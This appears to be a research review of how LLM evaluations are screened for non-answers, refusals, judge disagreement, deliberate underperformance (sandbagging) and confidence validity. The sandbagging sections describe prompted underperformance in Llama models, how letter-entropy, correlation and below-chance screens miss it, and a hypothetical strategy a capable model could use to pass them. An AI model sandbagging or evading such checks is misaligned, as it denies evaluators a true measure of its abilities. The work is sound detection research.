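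Jo and colleagues propose giving the model its own output and asking it again for the final answer. On 300 outputs where this method and the extraction rules disagreed, the method matched human readings far more often than the rules did. But in a similar comparison on maths problems, the method was correct in 16.3% of the disputed cases and the rules in 6.1%, so neither was correct in most of them. The method also produces an answer when the original reasoning never reached one, which happened in 2.8% to 6.8% of outputs on the main benchmark. For these outputs, it is closer to a second attempt than to a reading of the first, and it hides that the model never reached an answer.

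A parser-based pipeline can lower a model's score even when it reads the answer. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues, 2026) compared pattern-based grading of 36 models with an LLM's labels, which agreed with human labels 97.5% of the time. On open-ended maths, pattern-based grading lowered Llama-3 70B's accuracy by 30.4 points, and unread answers accounted for 29.0 of them. On multiple-choice questions, it lowered Qwen3 32B's accuracy by 23.8 points and its ranking by about 18 places, but unread answers accounted for only half a point. The rest of the loss arose when the software compared the extracted text with the answer key, so a count of unread answers would have exposed the problem with Llama's score but not Qwen's.

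The same flag can also mean different things for different models. In *norregel* (2026), a benchmark of numerical values in Norwegian law, the parser could not interpret 827 answers from Claude Haiku 4.5 and 604 from NB-Llama 8B. Claude Code read a random sample of 30 from each model. All 30 of Haiku's were refusals, while nine of NB-Llama's gave a single value in a format the parser couldn't read. A more tolerant parser recovered 113 of NB-Llama's answers and none of Haiku's.

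Two validity checks can disagree because they test different properties. *WORTH Benchmark* (2026) asked models to select sentences by number and return their selections in JSON, a structured text format. Of 70 replies, six had invalid JSON and three had unusable selections; only one had both problems. Raw agreement between the two checks is 90%, but kappa is about 0.18. An evaluator who discarded every reply with invalid JSON would lose five usable replies and keep two that cited nonexistent sentences.

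### Refusal detectors on the same replies

Phrase lists tend to miss refusals. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) tests detectors on 200 replies from 32 models, labeled by two people who agreed with a kappa of 0.81. A list of 31 phrases had a precision of 93% but missed 41 of the 94 refusals, so it would have given a refusal rate of about 29% instead of 47%. Its kappa with the human labels was 0.54, compared with 0.80 for a language model fine-tuned to detect refusals. In *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026), which used 50 replies to harmful instructions, a phrase list caught 36% of refusals and a safety model caught 84%. However, the phrase list flagged none of the replies that complied, while the safety model flagged 12% of them.

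The gap was narrower in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026). The study used XSTest, a set of 450 prompts that mixes unsafe requests with harmless ones that sound similar, such as how to "annihilate" bed bugs. String matching and WildGuard, a trained classifier, agreed on 83.6% of the replies. Three annotators were unanimous on 401 replies. WildGuard matched their judgment on 96.3% of those replies, and string matching did so on 90.0%.

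The detectors gave opposite verdicts on about 74 replies. Their error rates on the 401 clear cases mean that they disagreed on at most 55 of those (14%), so they must have disagreed on at least 19 of the 49 replies that divided the annotators (39%).

Much of the disagreement comes from different definitions of a refusal. In one case, the user asked where to take a friend for dinner, and the model asked what food the friend liked. WildGuard classified this as a refusal. The written criteria in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) classify a reply that only asks for clarification of a harmless, vague request as "ambiguous", neither a refusal nor an answer. To settle such cases, the evaluator has to choose one definition and use it for both screens.

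Two judges with the same definition can agree closely and still conflict with human readers. In *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026), an LLM judge sorted replies in six languages into refusals, compliance and unusable outputs. A second judge labelled 7,200 of the replies and agreed with the first at a kappa of at least 0.86 in every language. Native speakers then reviewed 320 of the first judge's labels in each Indian language. Their kappa with the judge was at least 0.85 in every language except Telugu, where it was 0.56. Four prompts accounted for 46 of the 68 disagreements in Telugu. The reviewers saw the judge's labels, which may have raised their agreement with it.

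### Garbled text, wrong languages and superficial checks

Two screens can agree on most replies and still disagree about a rare kind of non-answer. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (Broadwater and Broadwater, 2026) validated an automated judge on AIRBench, a benchmark of requests that test a model's safety. A rule first labels extremely short, repetitive or symbol-heavy replies as gibberish, and GPT-4o-mini classifies the rest. One of the researchers scored 200 replies without seeing the automated labels. The researcher and the judge agreed on whether a reply was a safety failure in 80.0% of cases, with a kappa of 0.598.

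That figure treats pure gibberish as harmless. If gibberish counts as a failure, agreement falls to 79.0% and kappa to 0.580. The change reverses the verdict on all ten replies labelled gibberish. The human reviewer had passed six of them and failed four, so the new rule creates six disagreements and removes four. Sensitivity rises from 76.0% to 80.2%, and precision falls from 81.1% to 77.0%. The human scale had no category for gibberish, so it is unclear why the reviewer passed six. The reviewer may have considered nonsense harmless, or some of the replies labelled gibberish may have been short but adequate refusals.

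Judges also seem to agree less with human reviewers when a reply is in the wrong language. Yeom and colleagues told their judge to assess only whether the facts were correct, regardless of language. The judge agreed with human reviewers on 81.5% of replies in the requested language, 74.3% of those in another language and 70.2% of those that mixed languages. The last two groups contained only about 150 and 92 replies, and the comparison doesn't adjust for differences between benchmarks, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

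The same study found a larger problem on multiple-choice questions, where the judge accepted 66.0% of the answers and the reviewers accepted 37.9%. A simple parser that compared the chosen letter with the key agreed with the reviewers about the letter in 98.1% of cases, although the researchers finalized its rules after the human ratings. Using the judge's labels would have reduced the measured accuracy gap between English and Hindi questions from 19.8 points to 3.8.

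A model can also write a full, relevant-looking response and still be wrong. Nitarach and colleagues used regular expressions (search patterns for text) to check whether 1,000 outputs mentioned enough transaction features, names of laundering schemes and structural clues. The check passed 84.5% of outputs with correct verdicts and 56.2% of those with wrong ones. Almost half of the outputs that failed (148 of 305) did so because they contained no reasoning at all. The researchers deliberately chose a sample with many errors, so these rates don't describe the models' ordinary output.

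On an earlier version of these checks, the regular expressions and three LLM judges agreed fairly well, with four-way kappas between 0.64 and 0.90. Agreement was lowest for structural clues, and when three people assessed 28 outputs for these clues, their kappa was only 0.10. The LLM judges had not received the transaction records, so they could confirm that an output mentioned a clue but not that the clue was in the records.

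## Do two screens of the same multiple-choice answers agree?

Screens for non-answers pass a model that gives readable letters but ignores the questions, as Llama-3-8B did in Cacioli's MMLU-Pro experiment. Cacioli also ran two statistical screens on those letters. One checks whether the answers concentrate on a single letter, and the other checks whether the content of the questions still affects which answers are right. The two screens agreed on three of six test conditions for each of two models.

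### Two statistics for a set of letters

Response-position entropy measures how evenly a model's answers spread over the option letters. If p1 is the share of answers on the first letter, p2 the share on the second, and so on up to K letters, the normalised form is

entropy = −(p1 ln p1 + p2 ln p2 + … + pK ln pK) / ln K.

Normalized entropy equals 1 when a model picks every letter equally often and 0 when it always picks the same letter. Suppose a model answering ten-option questions picks E half the time and splits the rest evenly among the other nine letters. E contributes 0.347 to the entropy and each other letter 0.161, for a total of 1.79. Dividing by ln 10, or 2.30, gives a normalized entropy of 0.78. If the model had picked F for the other half, the normalized entropy would be 0.30.

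The second statistic is the correlation between a question's difficulty and whether the model gets it right under a different instruction. Cacioli defines difficulty as 1 minus the share of correct answers under honest instructions. The correlation should be negative if the model still reads the questions, because it should do better on easier ones, and close to 0 if it ignores them.

Each model answered each question only once under honest instructions, so for a given model a question's difficulty was either 0 or 1. The correlation therefore compares the model's success rate on questions it had got right honestly with its rate on those it had got wrong. The correlation screen also needs an honest run for comparison, which an evaluator who suspects sandbagging may not have, whereas entropy can be calculated from the suspect answers alone.

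### Six instructions to underperform

Cacioli gave Llama-3-8B and the newer Llama-3.1-8B the same 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions, 500 each from physics, law, psychology and economics. Under honest instructions, the models scored 38.4% and 40.8%, with entropies of 0.97 and 0.98. Cacioli then tested six other instructions: a vague adversarial one; one to sandbag; one to imitate lower capability; one to invert answers; the two-step instruction (find the most likely answer, then choose another) that made Llama-3-8B choose option I; and one to choose the option least likely to be correct.

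Cacioli registered the cut-offs before collecting the data. The entropy screen flags a condition if entropy is below 0.90 and one letter receives more than 40% of the answers. The correlation screen flags a condition if the correlation is between −0.05 and 0.05.

| Instruction | Model | Accuracy | Entropy | Largest letter share | Correlation | Flagged by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | Llama-3 | 29.9% | 0.922 | 23.2% | −0.569 | neither |
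| Vague | Llama-3.1 | 32.6% | 0.921 | 25.0% | −0.579 | neither |
| Sandbag | Llama-3 | 21.7% | 0.696 | 49.6% | −0.371 | entropy |
| Sandbag | Llama-3.1 | 22.3% | 0.597 | 64.3% | −0.363 | entropy |
| Imitate | Llama-3 | 14.2% | 0.530 | 53.3% | −0.180 | entropy |
| Imitate | Llama-3.1 | 18.5% | 0.502 | 72.1% | −0.289 | entropy |
| Invert | Llama-3 | 13.5% | 0.859 | 32.7% | −0.116 | neither |
| Invert | Llama-3.1 | 18.2% | 0.836 | 28.7% | −0.273 | neither |
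| Two-step | Llama-3 | 9.9% | 0.006 | 99.9% | +0.069 | entropy |
| Two-step | Llama-3.1 | 12.8% | 0.202 | 87.4% | −0.007 | both |
| Least likely | Llama-3 | 16.9% | 0.803 | 35.5% | −0.168 | neither |
| Least likely | Llama-3.1 | 18.4% | 0.621 | 57.4% | −0.219 | entropy |

Cacioli expected the more specific instructions to push the models towards using content, perhaps with some reversals. The two-step instruction, one of the most specific, had the opposite effect in both models. No other instruction had two steps, so the experiment can't show whether the extra step or something else in the wording caused the collapse.

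The screens disagree most clearly in the sandbagging condition. Half of Llama-3's answers were E, but its accuracy and correlation imply that it still got right about 41% of the questions it had answered correctly under honest instructions, compared with 10% of the others. A model that ignored the questions would get about 10% of each group right. Llama-3.1's figures are almost the same, but under the two-step instruction it got about 13% of each group right.

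### How much agreement is three out of six?

Sorting the conditions by which screens flagged them gives the following counts.

| | Both | Entropy only | Correlation only | Neither | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0.18 |
| Both models | 1 | 6 | 0 | 5 | 0.12 |

Agreement is barely above chance, but each kappa is as high as these flag rates allow. The correlation screen flagged only one condition, which the entropy screen also flagged. This pattern resembles that of screens R and S, which differ only in strictness, but a single flag is weak evidence. If the correlation screen had picked one of the twelve conditions at random, there would have been a 58% chance that the entropy screen had flagged it too.

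The letter-share rule decides every verdict of the entropy screen. If one letter has more than 40% of the answers, entropy cannot exceed about 0.86, even when the other nine letters share the rest equally, so the requirement that entropy be below 0.90 never changes the result. Used alone, that requirement would flag ten of the twelve conditions, and the two screens would then agree on one of six for Llama-3 and two of six for Llama-3.1.

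When Cacioli tried a range of other cut-offs, agreement ranged from 33% to 83% on Llama-3 and stayed at three of six on Llama-3.1. Lowering the letter-share cut-off to 35% adds a flag on Llama-3's least-likely condition, which leaves two agreements. Raising it to 50% removes the flag on sandbagging, where the largest share was 49.6%, and widening the correlation band to 0.07 adds a flag on the two-step condition. Together, these two changes give five agreements.

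One of the disagreements between the screens on Llama-3 depends on a very small margin. The model gave the same letter 99.9% of the time, but its two-step correlation was +0.069, just outside the band, so under the registered rule it counted as still using content. The paper's text describes this correlation as effectively zero, and the 95% confidence interval, 0.027 to 0.109, includes the cut-off.

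Llama-3's honest answers can explain this correlation even if the model ignored the questions' content under the two-step instruction. In the honest run, its accuracy fell by about 2.8 percentage points with each later position of the correct answer. On that trend, it would have correctly answered about 29% of the questions whose answer was I, compared with 38% overall. A model that always chooses I is right on exactly those questions, which were harder than average for Llama-3, and this alone produces a correlation of about +0.07. Counting the condition as flagged by both screens raises Llama-3's agreement to four of six and the pooled kappa to 0.25.

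The two screens may also be wrong when they agree that a condition is fine. Both screens passed five of the twelve conditions, although accuracy in those five was well below the honest level. In one of them, Llama-3 scored 13.5%, against an honest level of 38.4%. A screen meant to detect scores that understate a model's ability should flag all twelve conditions. The entropy screen flagged seven and the correlation screen flagged one.

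Cacioli's control prompts have a similar problem. One of them put a nonsense question above real answer options, so the replies could not reflect knowledge of the question. Both models still spread their answers almost evenly across the letters, and the entropy screen passed them. Cacioli counts these passes as correct because nobody had told the models to underperform, but an evaluator looking for answers that ignore the question would count them as misses.

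### One scale or two?

Cacioli concludes that the two screens measure partly independent dimensions of validity, much as separate validity scales do in a personality test. A simpler explanation is that the models chose answers by position on some questions and by content on others.

A hypothetical model scores 40% when it answers honestly, and its honest answers are spread evenly over ten letters. When told to underperform, it answers E regardless of content on a random subset of the questions and answers the rest honestly. The results depend on the size of that subset.

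| Questions answered E regardless | Share of answers on E | Entropy | Accuracy | Correlation | Flagged by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 32.5% | 0.92 | 32.5% | −0.78 | neither |
| 50% | 55% | 0.73 | 25% | −0.57 | entropy |
| 90% | 91% | 0.22 | 13% | −0.15 | entropy |
| 98% | 98.2% | 0.06 | 10.6% | −0.03 | both |

The entropy screen starts to flag this model when position determines a third of its answers, while the correlation screen does so only at about 97%. Between those points the screens disagree, even though only that share has changed. In this range, the entropy flag correctly indicates that many answers don't depend on the question, and the correlation screen's pass correctly indicates that many others do.

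Ok, Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, prove a related result for models tested on every rotation of the options. If a model sticks with the same option wherever it appears, its answers land once on each letter. Only answers that change with the order can make the letter shares uneven, and the unevenness is exactly a product:

standard deviation of letter shares = flip rate × positional skew.

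The flip rate is the share of questions where the chosen option changes when the options are reordered, and the positional skew is the standard deviation of the letter shares among those questions. In the second row of the table, half the questions flip and all of their answers are E, so the score is 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. A model that flips on every question but picks E only 55% of the time would also score 0.15. The two models would have the same letter shares and therefore the same entropy.

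Ok and colleagues measured both factors in 41 open-weight models under ordinary instructions. Answers flipped mostly on questions where the model gave its top two options similar probabilities, so order matters most when a model is unsure. If models told to underperform also choose by position mainly on hard questions, they could pick some letters far more often than others while the difficulty correlation stayed strong.

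A single scale doesn't explain all of Cacioli's results, however, because the two screens would then rank the conditions in the same order, and they agree only on the extremes. In both models, the two-step instruction has the lowest entropy and the correlation closest to zero, and the vague instruction has the highest entropy and the strongest correlation. The four conditions in between come out in nearly the opposite order. Sandbagging and imitation have lower entropy than inversion and least-likely selection, which suggests less use of content, but their stronger correlations suggest more.

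Agreement also varies when both screens flag the same number of conditions. For Llama-3, a looser correlation cut-off that flags three conditions would pick the two-step, inversion and least-likely ones, but only the two-step condition is among the three that the entropy screen flags. For Llama-3.1, where the entropy screen flags four, the screens would share three. If the entropy screen were tightened to flag one condition per model, both screens would flag only the two-step instruction.

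The instructions may explain the reversed order. To invert an answer or pick the least likely option, a model has to use the content to avoid the correct choice. When it succeeds, its accuracy falls most on the questions it could have answered, and the correlation moves towards zero. The correlation would become positive if the model avoided every correct answer. A weak correlation in these two conditions could therefore mean that the model was using the content effectively. The screens would still measure different things, as Cacioli says, but the correlation would not cleanly measure engagement with the questions. Six conditions per model are too few to tell whether this explanation is right.

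Other screens provide better evidence that response patterns carry more than one kind of signal. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) told models to be as cautious as possible on a benchmark of harmful requests, so that they would look safer than they normally are. Some prompts asked for this caution on every request and others only on certain ones. A "person-fit" screen looks for improbable patterns, such as failing easy items while passing hard ones. With its cut-off set to flag 10% of ordinary models, it caught at least 90% of the runs with selective caution but only 35% of those with uniform caution. A second screen, which compared each model's estimated ability with an earlier estimate, caught 84% of the uniform runs. Because the researchers knew which behaviour they had induced here, they could link each screen's misses to it.

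### A below-chance test that found nothing

Cacioli's interest in letter patterns began with a different screen. Psychologists who suspect that someone is faking memory loss can use a forced-choice test. Someone who remembers nothing should score about at chance, so a score well below chance suggests that the person knows the answers and is avoiding them. *Below-Chance Blindness* (Cacioli, 2026) applied this test to Llama-3-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Phi-3.5-mini, with a prompt telling each model to underperform deliberately and act like a much weaker model.

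Three models each answered 500 ten-option questions in each of four subjects, giving twelve model-subject pairs. The test could reliably flag accuracies of about 6% or lower, compared with the 10% expected by chance. It flagged none of the twelve pairs, and the lowest accuracy was 15.6%.

There was little to detect in Qwen and Phi, which mostly ignored the instruction to do badly and kept the same answers on 61% to 89% of the questions, depending on the subject. Llama-3-8B's entropy fell from 0.977 to 0.793, and 58% of its answers were E or F. A below-chance test cannot detect this strategy if the correct answers are spread evenly over the letters, because always picking E is right about 10% of the time and any honest answers mixed in push accuracy above that. On physics questions whose correct answer was E, Llama-3-8B's accuracy rose by 32.7 points when Cacioli told it to do badly.

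This run would also have passed the rule that Cacioli registered for the later six-instruction experiment, since no letter made up more than 31.8% of the answers. In two later sandbagging runs with the same model and questions, about half the answers were E.

The below-chance test is more useful when a model does avoid the correct answer. When asked for the option least likely to be correct, Qwen scored 2.4% to 5.4% in three subjects and 12.0% in law, while Phi scored 3.0% to 8.4%. The lowest of these scores are clearly below chance, but each score is based on only about 167 questions, so Phi's 8.4% is statistically indistinguishable from guessing. Llama-3-8B never scored below 10%, even with this prompt.

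Earlier work had produced below-chance scores with a more forceful instruction. *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (Tice, Kreer and colleagues, 2024) used a prompt telling Phi-3-medium that humanity's future depended on its getting the vast majority of questions wrong. Random noise was then added to the model's weights, since noise can disrupt sandbagging before it destroys ability. On a set of grade-school science questions, the model's best score with noise was about 10.3 times its original score. Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so the original score must have been below 10%, far under the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Whether a below-chance test detects sandbagging therefore depends on the model and the wording of the prompt.

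### What happens when the options move

Llama-3-8B's preference for E might have come from the questions, for instance if the benchmark tended to place tempting wrong answers at E. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (Cacioli, 2026) tested this by repeating the sandbagging instruction after rotating each question's ten options by one to nine places. The model should give the same letter as before if it chooses by position, and follow its chosen option to the new letter if it chooses by content.

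Cacioli's registered rule allowed the conclusion that the model was tracking position only if it chose the same letter on more than 50% of questions. Llama-3-8B repeated the letter on 37.3%, followed the content on 19.7% and did neither on 43.0%, so the result was ambiguous. But the overall distribution of letters barely changed. E received 51.2% of the answers before the rotation and 49.9% after it, and the two sets of letter shares had a correlation of 0.9994. Cacioli interprets this as a stable pull towards certain letters. Changing the order alters the whole input, so the model answers E on different questions even though E's total share stays about the same.

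The paper compares the 37.3% with a chance rate of 10%, but that rate is too low for a model that answers E half the time. If the model had drawn its letters at random and independently from these two distributions, it would have repeated the same letter on about 31% of the questions and appeared to follow the content on about 8%. The observed rates are about 6 points higher for letters and 12 points higher for content. At the level of single questions, the evidence that the model followed content is at least as strong as the evidence that it repeated a letter.

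The model was also right far more often when the correct answer was at E (72.1%) than when it was at A (4.3%). Cacioli takes this as evidence that the model chose mainly by position. But a model that ignored content would have chosen E about half the time whether or not E was correct. The gap is proportionally larger for F and G, where the model got 33.3% and 34.0% of the questions right, although those letters received only 17.5% and 12.8% of its answers overall. The model leaned heavily towards E and its neighbours, but content still influenced its answers. This fits the correlation of −0.371 in the sandbagging condition of the six-instruction experiment.

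The two tests of reordering disagree because one compares the share of each letter across a whole test condition, while the other compares individual answers. The shares can stay the same even when thousands of individual answers change. When Cacioli sampled five answers per question with some randomness and took the most common one, the same-letter rate fell to 18.1%, but the correlation between the letter shares was still 0.9988.

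### Small models that were told to fail

All three of Cacioli's studies used compressed versions of models with at most 8 billion parameters and induced underperformance with an explicit prompt. The reordering result comes from Llama-3-8B alone, because the other two models did not comply enough to qualify for the test. The main experiments also took each model's single most probable answer, which may make a preference for one letter look more extreme than random sampling would.

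Larger models show much less positional preference under honest instructions. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) placed the correct answers to questions from the MMLU benchmark at each of four positions in turn. With a plain prompt, Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy varied by 15.3 points across positions and GPT-5.2's by 3.6. Letting DeepSeek-V3.2 reason at length before answering reduced the effect further. But GPT-5.2's accuracy still varied by 20.8 points on questions in Chinese. Ok and colleagues detected no uneven use of letters in three more recent closed models tested on English questions.

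None of these results shows what a large model would do if it underperformed on purpose. Cacioli suggests that a more capable model might use the content of the answers to avoid correct ones, which would leave no pattern in the letters. Such a model could also make the screens disagree in a way that the Llama models did not. Suppose it answers a tenth of the questions honestly, and on the rest picks at random among the nine options it believes are wrong. It would correctly answer 10% of the questions it knows, all from the honest tenth, and 10% of those it doesn't know, by chance. Its letters would be evenly spread and its accuracy would match guessing, so it would pass both the entropy screen and the below-chance test. The correlation would be zero, so the correlation screen would flag the model for ignoring the questions, even though it had used the content of every one.

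## How far does a screen's verdict depend on its cut-off, format and sample?

Small changes to the cut-offs altered how often the entropy and correlation screens agreed. A single screen's verdict may also change when the evaluator moves a cut-off, asks for the same information differently or samples other questions. The screen for stated confidence is a useful test case because Cacioli has applied it to several sets of questions, with two ways of asking for confidence and at six cut-offs. Cacioli also revised the screen's rules and corrected its data between April and November 2026, and several verdicts changed.

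### How the screen reaches a verdict

Gemini 3.1 Pro's decisions to keep or withdraw its answers to 452 two-option questions were as follows.

| | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | 411 | 23 |
| Withdrawn | 17 | 1 |

The screen computes three indices from these counts. The first two are the kept-error rate, here 23 of 24 wrong answers, or 95.8%, and the withdrawn-correct rate, here 17 of 428 correct answers, or 4.0%. The third, the contrast, compares withdrawals on the two kinds of answer:

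contrast = share of correct answers withdrawn − share of wrong answers withdrawn.

For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the contrast is 4.0% − 4.2%, or −0.2 percentage points. If a model's confidence is informative, the contrast is well below zero, because the model withdraws wrong answers more often than correct ones. The contrast is zero if the model keeps every answer or withdraws every answer, and close to zero if it decides at random. An evaluator needs the other two indices to distinguish these cases.

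The screen applies its rules in a fixed order:

1. Exclude non-answers and any confidence value that the software supplied, and report how many there were.
2. If the withdrawn-correct rate is at least 50%, the model is Invalid, provided that the lower end of the rate's 95% confidence interval is above 40%.
3. If the kept-error rate is at least 95%, the model is Invalid, provided that the lower end of its interval is above 90%.
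4. If the contrast is above zero, the model is Invalid, provided that its interval excludes zero.
5. If an index crosses its threshold but the interval does not meet the condition, the model is Indeterminate.
6. If no index crosses a threshold, the model is Valid only if the whole interval for the contrast lies below zero. Otherwise it is Indeterminate.

Each rate needs at least ten answers in its denominator. If the model made too few errors for the contrast and no other rule applies, the screen labels the model Uncertifiable.

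Gemini 3.1 Pro easily passes the second rule. Its kept-error rate exceeds 95%, but with only 24 errors the interval starts at 79.8%, so the verdict is Indeterminate. The result suggests blanket confidence, where a model keeps nearly every answer whether or not it is right, but doesn't establish it.

Certification depends on the number of errors, not the number of questions. For a kept-error rate L, the lower end of the interval exceeds 90% once the number of errors is above

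0.346 / (L − 0.90)².

To certify blanket confidence, the screen needs 35 errors from a model that keeps every wrong answer and 139 from one that keeps 95% of them. At the rate Gemini 3.1 Pro keeps wrong answers, it needs 102 errors, which would take about 1,900 questions of similar difficulty. Half of the 20 models that Cacioli tested made fewer than 35 errors, so the screen could not have certified blanket confidence for those models even if they had kept every wrong answer.

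### Twenty models on 452 questions

In the corrected version of November 2026, Cacioli classifies 15 of the 20 models as Valid, four as Indeterminate and one as Invalid. The five that did not pass have little in common.

| Model | Errors | Kept-error rate | Withdrawn-correct rate | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 6 | too few errors | 94.6% | Invalid |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24 | 95.8% | 4.0% | Indeterminate |
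| Qwen3 80B Thinking | 27 | 96.3% | 0.7% | Indeterminate |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 22 | 90.9% | 2.8% | Indeterminate |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 87 | 51.7% | 37.8% | Indeterminate |

These are also the five models whose decisions had no statistically detectable positive correlation with correctness. That follows from the sixth rule, so the screen finds nothing that a direct test of the correlation would miss. It does add a reason for each failure, so an evaluator could ask DeepSeek-R1 for its confidence in another way, collect more errors from Gemini 3.1 Pro, or stop using GPT-5.4 nano's signal.

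A model can receive a Valid verdict while keeping most of its wrong answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro kept 27 of its 30 wrong answers but passed because the three answers it withdrew were all wrong. Its withdrawals are informative, but an evaluator who used them to filter out errors would catch only a tenth of the errors.

The verdicts in these data depend much more on the sample than on the exact threshold for the kept-error rate. Moving the threshold anywhere between 93% and 97% changes no verdict. But when Cacioli drew 1,000 random halves of each model's questions and applied the screen to each half, only 6 of the 20 models got the same verdict as on the full set at least 90% of the time.

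The lowest figure was 27%, for Gemma 3 1B. This model is only narrowly Valid on the full set, where the interval for its contrast ends at −1.2 points, and a smaller sample widens the interval so that it often includes zero. GLM-5's decisions track correctness better than any other model's, yet the halves reproduced its Valid verdict only 58% of the time. It made 20 errors, and about 41% of random halves contain fewer than ten of them, too few for the screen to compute the contrast. The instability therefore comes almost entirely from a shortage of errors and is little evidence of a weak signal. Halving the sample is also a harsh test, and a fresh set of 452 questions would probably reproduce more of the verdicts.

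### Moving the cut-off

Many evaluations ask the model to state its confidence in each answer from 0 to 100 instead of deciding whether to keep or withdraw it. The evaluator must then choose a cut-off and count every answer at or above it as kept. Suppose a model gives 900 correct and 100 wrong answers, and states only three levels of confidence.

| Stated confidence | Correct answers | Wrong answers |
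|---|---|---|
| 85 | 90 | 40 |
| 95 | 450 | 45 |
| 100 | 360 | 15 |

The screen's verdict on these answers changes twice as the cut-off rises.

| Cut-off | Kept-error rate | Withdrawn-correct rate | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100% | 0% | Invalid |
| 90 | 60% | 10% | Valid |
| 100 | 15% | 60% | Invalid |

Each verdict is correct for its cut-off. A system that withholds answers with a stated confidence below 50 would never withhold one of this model's, while requiring 100 would discard most of its correct answers. The AUROC measures how well the confidence ranks answers without using a cut-off. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. Chance is 0.5 and perfect ranking is 1. The invented model's AUROC is 0.70 in all three rows.

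Real models behave much like this one. In *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas*, Cacioli (2026) collected answers and confidences from 33 models on up to 1,500 MMLU questions each. The median model stated a confidence of at least 90 on 91% of its questions. At a cut-off of 50, the screen classifies 24 of the 33 models as Invalid. Between 90 and 95, it classifies 28 or 29 as Valid. At 100, most verdicts reverse again because most correct answers fall below the cut-off.

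An evaluator could treat the screen at 50 and the screen at 90 as two screens and measure their agreement. The first flags 24 models as Invalid and the second flags four, so their kappa cannot exceed 0.10, even if the 24 include all four. Like screens R and S, they differ in strictness, and here the difference is large enough that the same models look mostly unusable at 50 and mostly fine at 90.

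Choosing the cut-off from the data does not solve the problem. In a draft of the corrected paper, Cacioli used each model's median confidence as the cut-off. So many answers were at the median that the verdicts depended on how the software treated ties. Counting ties as high confidence made 31 of the 33 models Valid, and counting them as low confidence made 28 of the 33 Invalid. Cacioli now recommends choosing one cut-off in advance, preferably the threshold that a deployed system will use. Trying several cut-offs gives an uninformative signal more chances to pass. For example, Gemma 3 12B is Valid at a cut-off of 95 although its AUROC of 0.505 is indistinguishable from chance.

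The same kind of cut-off can create a pattern that isn't in the underlying numbers. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) compared models' stated confidence, adjusted to match accuracy, with how consistently the models answered when sampled ten times. With a cut-off of 0.5 on both measures, 90 cases combined low confidence with consistent answers, and only 9 showed the reverse. The reverse could hardly occur, because the adjusted confidence never rose above 0.5 in eight of the nine groups of questions. The cut-off therefore made the models appear to have a strong tendency to be too cautious. Without it, the average difference between the two measures was −0.006.

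New questions change verdicts less than a new cut-off does. Twenty models also answered a second set of 500 MMLU questions, only 71 of which were in the first set. The verdicts from the two sets matched for 65% of the models at a cut-off of 50, 80% at 90 and 90% at 95. Most models are Valid at the higher cut-offs, so chance would produce about 60% agreement at a cut-off of 90. The AUROCs from the two sets correlated at 0.88, so the ranking of models is more stable than the verdicts.

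The subject of the questions also matters. Across the 33 models, the average AUROC was 0.750 on applied and professional questions, such as law and medicine, and 0.655 on formal reasoning. Results for individual models by subject were too noisy to rely on, because accurate models make few errors in any one subject.

### Asking for confidence in another way

Across the 20 models, results on the keep-or-withdraw question were almost uncorrelated (−0.07) with how well numeric confidence worked. DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3 80B Thinking failed the keep-or-withdraw test or avoided an Invalid verdict only because they made too few errors. Yet their numeric confidence on MMLU had AUROCs of 0.745 to 0.769, and all three were Valid at a cut-off of 90. Gemma 3 1B, 12B and 27B passed the keep-or-withdraw test, but their AUROCs on MMLU were between 0.498 and 0.566, and all three were Invalid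 at 90.

This comparison is weaker evidence about format than it looks, because the two tests also used different questions, and either difference could explain the result. With 20 models, the 95% interval for the correlation runs from about −0.50 to 0.38, so a moderate relationship is also possible. The results for the three Gemma models are still enough to refute the April version's claim that a model that passes with one format will also pass with the other.

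Ghosh and colleagues asked five Qwen2.5 models for their confidence on the same questions in three formats: a number from 0 to 100, one of five verbal labels, and a choice between answering and passing. Before the experiment, they set 0.60 as the minimum correlation for treating the formats as interchangeable. The correlation was 0.126 between the number and the labels, 0.247 between the labels and the choice, and −0.069 between the number and the choice.

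Part of the reason is that the stated confidence levels barely varied, since 13,121 of 15,000 were 90 or higher. But the models' choices also contradicted their stated confidence. A correct answer earned one point and a wrong one lost two, so answering gains points on average whenever the chance of being right is above two thirds. A model that is 90% sure should therefore always answer, but the models declined to answer in 26.8% of the cases where they had stated 90 or more.

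Smaller changes to the format usually have smaller effects. *Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026) varied the confidence scale for six larger models. On the 0–100 scale, the three most common values made up 78% to 92% of the stated confidences. On a 0–20 scale, confidence separated right from wrong answers better, relative to the model's ability at the task. On the paper's measure of this, where 1 means that no information is lost, GPT-5.2 rose from 0.92 to 0.95 and Llama 4 Maverick from 0.82 to 0.89. In *I-CALM* (2026), the quality of GPT-4o mini's stated confidence on a set of factual questions stayed about the same across several reporting formats. This result covers one model and one dataset, and average quality can stay the same even if the confidence in individual answers changes.

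The wording around the scale can matter more. Yang, Tsai and Yamada (2024), in *On Verbalized Confidence Scores for LLMs*, tested 11 models on 10 benchmarks with 17 ways of prompting for confidence, and concluded that reliability depends strongly on how the evaluator asks. When Cacioli applied the screen to their data at a cut-off of 90, 19% to 60% of model-benchmark combinations were Invalid, depending on the prompt. Some verdicts held across benchmarks. With the basic prompt, Qwen1.5-7B was Invalid on all ten benchmarks at cut-offs of both 50 and 90, because its confidence hardly varied.

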